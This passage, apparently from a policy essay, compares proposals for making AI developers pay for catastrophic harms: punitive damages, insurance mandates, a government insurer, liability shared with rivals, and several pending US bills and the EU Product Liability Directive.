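Finally, the developer's assets still limit what it can pay. A developer with $20 billion could pay in full for a near miss that revealed up to about a 2% chance of a $1 trillion loss. It would pay no more for a near miss that revealed a 20% chance, so the incentive stops growing once the chance of such a loss exceeds about 2%. Insurance would not help much in California or New York, which do not let insurers pay punitive damages on a policyholder's behalf.

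To address some of these problems, Weil suggests that legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. A developer could not train or release a system until an insurer agreed to sell it a policy it could afford. This would restrain an over-optimistic developer even without a near miss, but only if insurers could judge the risk better than the developer.

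### An insurance mandate for a few developers

Trout wants to create an insurer that could do this. Under his plan, the law would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialized insurer, preferably a mutual, would cover all of these developers.

The insurer would be a monopoly so that it could recover what it spent on safety. Unlike the factory in the earlier example, a developer could not switch to a cheaper rival. Mutual ownership would limit the danger of overcharging, because the developers would own any profit from high premiums.

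Trout thinks a broad mandate with low limits would be worse. He finds that insurers have less to correct when accidents are small or affect only a company's customers, because customers already punish a company for bad products. If every business that sold AI software had to buy $10 million of coverage, insurers would spend most of their effort on those accidents and cover almost none of the losses from a catastrophe.

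He would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. If a developer with $20 billion moves $5 billion into its own captive, it gets a certificate of insurance but still has only $20 billion to lose, and nobody outside the company has a reason to inspect the developer.

The mandate requires insurance, but not enough to cover a catastrophe. Trout estimates that private insurers would provide at most about $20 billion, or 2% of a $1 trillion loss. Coverage could even make the richest developers less careful. Under the mandate, Alphabet's insurer would pay the first $20 billion of damages, which Alphabet would have to pay itself today.

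Trout could reply that the insurer's inspections matter more than its coverage, since he does not think developers take risks mainly because they would be unable to pay for the damage. An insurer with money at stake could correct an overconfident founder's estimate of the danger, or fund research that no single developer would pay for. The plan is therefore limited by the insurer's understanding of AI safety, which is what Schwarcz and Wolff doubt most.

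Trout also considers the political objections that insurers might lobby to protect their new business and that an insurance mandate might replace direct regulation. The second is more worrying, because legislators could believe they had dealt with catastrophic risk after insuring 2% of it. In nuclear power, however, the government required insurance while also regulating reactors closely.

### The government as insurer

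In 2024, Trout proposed that the government cover losses from uninsurable risks, meaning possible losses too large or too uncertain for private insurers. Developers would have to pay the government a fee based on the risk they create.

If experts estimated that a developer had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster in the next year, its fee would be $1 billion. Safeguards that halved the chance would lower the fee by $500 million, which is also the reduction in expected harm. A developer with $20 billion in assets would therefore have as much reason to adopt them as one that could pay the full $1 trillion. Because the government would collect the fee before any disaster, it would also discourage risks of human extinction, after which no court could award damages.

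The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that rewards people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, sincere answers tend to meet this test because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. The government would spend the fees on safety research and use developers' contributions to decide which projects to support.

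This plan comes closest to removing the limit on developers' losses, but it relies entirely on estimates of the risk. Nobody can check a forecast of a 1-in-1,000 disaster in time, unlike forecasts of rain, which soon show whether a forecaster's odds are accurate. A developer that could save $500 million a year through lower estimates would also gain far more from them than from any survey reward. The government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee, but all developers would still benefit if the whole industry looked safer.

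Experts might also disagree by a factor of 100, which would change the fee from $1 billion to $10 million or $100 billion. Even a rough fee could be better than the current charge of zero, provided it falls when a developer becomes safer. Like insurance premiums that ignore care, a fee based only on a company's size would not reward a developer for becoming safer. It might even be worse than no fee, because the government would pay for damage that the developer must now pay for up to the limit of its assets.

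Some developers could not afford a fee that accurately reflected their risk. The fee for a 1% annual chance of a $16 trillion disaster would be $160 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A developer facing that fee would have to become safer or stop. If the risk estimate was right, that would be the correct result unless the system greatly benefited people other than its developer.

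### Making rivals pay

Under Friedman's proposal, if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, other developers would jointly cover the rest. Riskier developers would pay larger shares.

In the opening example, the developer pays $20 billion of a $1 trillion loss and four rivals owe the other $980 billion. If their shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the riskiest rival owes $392 billion and the safest owes $98 billion. If such a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the riskiest rival faces an expected cost of $392 million a year from another developer's mistakes. This gives it a reason to share its safety research, demand inspections and report competitors that neglect safety. It can also reduce its own share by becoming safer.

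The developer that decides whether to launch still loses only its own $20 billion, so all the extra deterrence has to come from its rivals. In the nuclear industry, sharing the cost of accidents did not lead reactor operators to police one another before Three Mile Island. Friedman's rule would put much more money at risk than the nuclear scheme does, and with only a handful of developers, each would find it harder to leave the monitoring to others. But a power to inspect or delay a rival's product could easily become a way to hold back competition.

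The rivals might not be able to pay either. Five developers with $20 billion each could pay $100 billion between them, a tenth of the loss. The disaster would probably lower the value of every AI company just when payment was due, and it could bankrupt careful developers too. Friedman's rule works best if at least some of the developers are as rich as Alphabet. It doesn't depend on compulsory insurance or minimum assets, though developers might start demanding both from one another.

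The table compares the proposals for a developer with assets of $20 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a loss of $1,000 billion. The figures are in billions of dollars and assume fair premiums and fees.

| | Developer pays before a disaster | Victims can collect after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | 0 | 20 |
| Weil's punitive damages | 1 for each near miss | What is left of the 20 |
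| Insurance mandate with 20 of coverage | 0.02 a year | About 40 |
| Government insurer | 1 a year | 1,000 |
| Liability shared with rivals | 0 | 1,000, if the rivals have 980 |

### Regulation, contracts and the cost to innovation

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, and his co-authors rank regulation above tort law, under which injured people sue for damages. The case for that ranking is strongest for catastrophes, because a regulator can stop a dangerous launch before anyone is hurt, and a company has to obey whether or not it has money. Liability has an advantage where the regulator knows less than the developer, because it lets the developer choose the precautions. It also covers harms that nobody wrote a rule about. These are good reasons to keep liability alongside regulation, but they matter less when the possible loss is 50 times what the developer owns.

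Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, worries more that lawsuits would harm innovation. He points out that the law has restricted liability for many new American technologies, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and cell phone towers. He would let developers and their business customers divide the risks of AI agents by contract, and would shield participating developers from tort claims. He has also suggested protecting developers that accept oversight by a regulator or follow recognized safety standards.

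The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) also favor letting developers and users allocate liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who never signed the contract. Ball's contracts could include terms for compensating third parties, but the third parties would not help negotiate those terms.

Ball thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak reason to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. He does not offer his own plan as an answer to catastrophes, but he mentions collective insurance like that of the nuclear industry as a possible long-term solution. He is therefore closer to Trout on catastrophic risk than his general opposition to lawsuits suggests.

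In a more detailed version of the nuclear idea, Allen recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop for AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act and introduced in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, since insurers cannot set premiums without knowing how frequent and how large losses are. It would also license independent organizations to verify AI systems. A backstop would get money to victims, but it would also subsidize developers if they paid too little for it, as critics say the cap on nuclear liability subsidizes the nuclear industry.

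### The American preference for liability

The Trump administration agrees more with Ramakrishnan's critics than with him. According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Trump has added that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

Existing law may not make AI developers bear catastrophic losses. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In the same article, Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable. General liability law also lets a developer operate with no insurance and almost no assets, so the Trump administration's approach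 does not address developers who can't pay for the harm they cause.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc describes the developers' duty as putting reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

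Criminal penalties could deter a developer's managers even if the company cannot pay damages or fines, because the managers could go to prison. For this to work, prosecutors would have to charge individuals, and juries would have to agree that a particular person was responsible for what a model did. Neither account of the bill mentions a requirement to carry insurance or hold assets.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, goes further on liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

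Strict liability would help victims who cannot find out what went wrong inside a developer's laboratory. It would also make developers pay for accidents that happen even when they are careful, which gives them a reason to limit risky activities. But in Shavell's model, a firm that can pay for only part of the harm may take less care under strict liability than under a negligence rule. The negligence rule has this advantage only if courts can tell how much care is enough, which is doubtful for AI. According to Stanciuc, the draft changes what victims must prove but does not require developers to be able to pay them.

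The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would let people bring product liability claims against AI developers under federal law. A company that deployed the system could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). If the developer is bankrupt, the deployer may have to stay in the case, which gives a bank or hospital that deploys AI a reason to avoid developers that could not pay for an accident. The bill's main headings cover liability, unfair contract terms, enforcement and the registration of foreign providers, but not insurance.

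### The Senate's duty of care

Senate negotiators have discussed a plan that would apply before any accident occurs. It would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government could block the release of some models, with federal courts involved in the decision. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

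None of the powers in these reports concerns a developer's insurance or assets, and their effectiveness would depend less on either. If the government blocks a launch, it does not matter whether the developer could have paid for a disaster the launch might have caused. The government instead has the difficult task of recognizing a dangerous model in advance and persuading a court that it is right.

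The talks had stalled by late September 2026, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). A week later, on the day of Trahan's proposal, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

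A federal law could also remove liability that states have created. The Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would do the same, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* explains. Another federal draft, however, would leave ordinary state claims for negligence and defective products alone, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

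### A strict liability bill for the states

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, has written a law for states to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
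- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

The bill would apply to developers of general-purpose models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, a threshold that each state could change. Developers could not argue in their defense that the model had acted autonomously. The bill also declares that an AI system cannot own property or make contracts, which rules out Salib and Goldstein's plan to give such systems something to lose.

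If several developers worked on the same model, such as when one trained it and another made it more capable, the bill would let victims collect full damages from any frontier developer that contributed to the harm. That developer could then recover part of the money from the others. If a start-up caused a disaster with a modified version of a rich company's model, victims could seek full damages from the rich company. Unlike Friedman's plan, the bill would not charge rivals that did not work on the model.

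The bill would also void any contract in which a customer promises to pay the developer's liability for a catastrophe. A developer that released a model for anyone to download would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions.

Under the bill, a parent company would be liable if it had day-to-day authority over how its subsidiary developed or released AI models, much like the Bestfoods rule for toxic sites. Passive investors and lenders would be exempt, and ordinary shareholders would keep their limited liability. But the bill also gives a cautious parent a reason to stay out of its AI subsidiary's day-to-day decisions, which may not make the subsidiary safer.

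The bill contains no insurance or asset requirement. This omission is strange because the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the case for the bill, describes the possible harm as too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. If so, victims who win in court will not be fully compensated. The law could still deter a valuable company, because its owners would lose its future profits as well as its assets. A developer with little money and few prospects would have much less reason to change its behavior.

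The bill's thresholds also exclude smaller failures. Victims of a failure that destroyed $900 million of property, rather than $1.1 billion, would still have to rely on ordinary law, for example by proving negligence. If most accidents that could serve as warnings are small, the bill would give developers no new reason to learn from them.

The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and make companies throughout the AI supply chain jointly liable. Victims could then collect from more companies, including some that had little influence over the model's safety.

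### Shields and safe harbors

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect developers from lawsuits over many of the same disasters, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. To qualify, a developer must not have acted intentionally or recklessly and must have published safety and transparency reports. The reported conditions do not require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum level of assets. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

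This would reduce the most that a qualifying developer can lose. In the earlier care model, the firm with assets of 20 can lose all 20 in an accident, so it spends 0.4 on care. If it can get full protection by publishing reports that cost 0.01, it has nothing to lose in court and no reason to spend more. The chance of an accident then rises from 7.1% to 10%, and the victims get nothing.

Suppose instead that a stricter safe harbor protects the firm only if it spends 1.8 on care. Without protection, the firm's spending on care and its average payments to victims total slightly more than 1.8, so it will choose to spend the 1.8. This more than quadruples its care and lowers the chance of an accident to 3.6%. A well-designed safe harbor can therefore prevent more accidents than liability does when a firm could pay for only 4% of the harm. It works for the same reason as a negligence rule.

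The conditions on a liability shield therefore matter more than the shield itself. Avoiding recklessness is a lower standard than taking reasonable care, so the Illinois bill is closer to the example of the firm that only publishes reports, unless courts interpret recklessness broadly. Other states have considered protecting companies that follow established practices, such as a federal framework for managing AI risks, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. Such a framework could require real precautions, but a company might also satisfy it mainly with paperwork.

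The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, is narrower. It would give developers conditional immunity for errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products at work, but not if the developers committed fraud or knowingly misrepresented a product. This immunity is easier to defend than immunity for harm to strangers, because the professional would usually have insurance and some knowledge of the task. However, few professionals could pay for a catastrophe, and a developer with immunity would not need to insure itself against those claims.

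### Europe's product liability law

The European Union has already revised its Product Liability Directive to explicitly cover software, including AI systems. The new rules apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A producer is liable for harm from a defective product even if the producer was not careless. The victim must normally prove the defect and that it caused the harm, but a court can order the producer to disclose evidence and can presume either point if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

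The revised directive also stops countries from capping a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect. The 1985 version allowed such a cap if it was at least €70 million, so a company with billions in assets could owe far less than it owned. Under the new version, only the company's assets limit what it can lose.

The directive still leaves out many losses. Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial harm. A business that lost $100 million because of an AI agent's mistake would have to rely on its contract or national law.

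In 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, backed by compulsory insurance. The European Commission proposed a milder law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a careless company had caused harm through an AI system. It would have left strict liability and compulsory insurance for a later review. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

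The revised directive therefore applies without any requirement that producers carry insurance or hold enough assets to pay. If a producer is insolvent, the directive allows member states to compensate victims through a national scheme, preferably without using public money, but does not require them to set one up.
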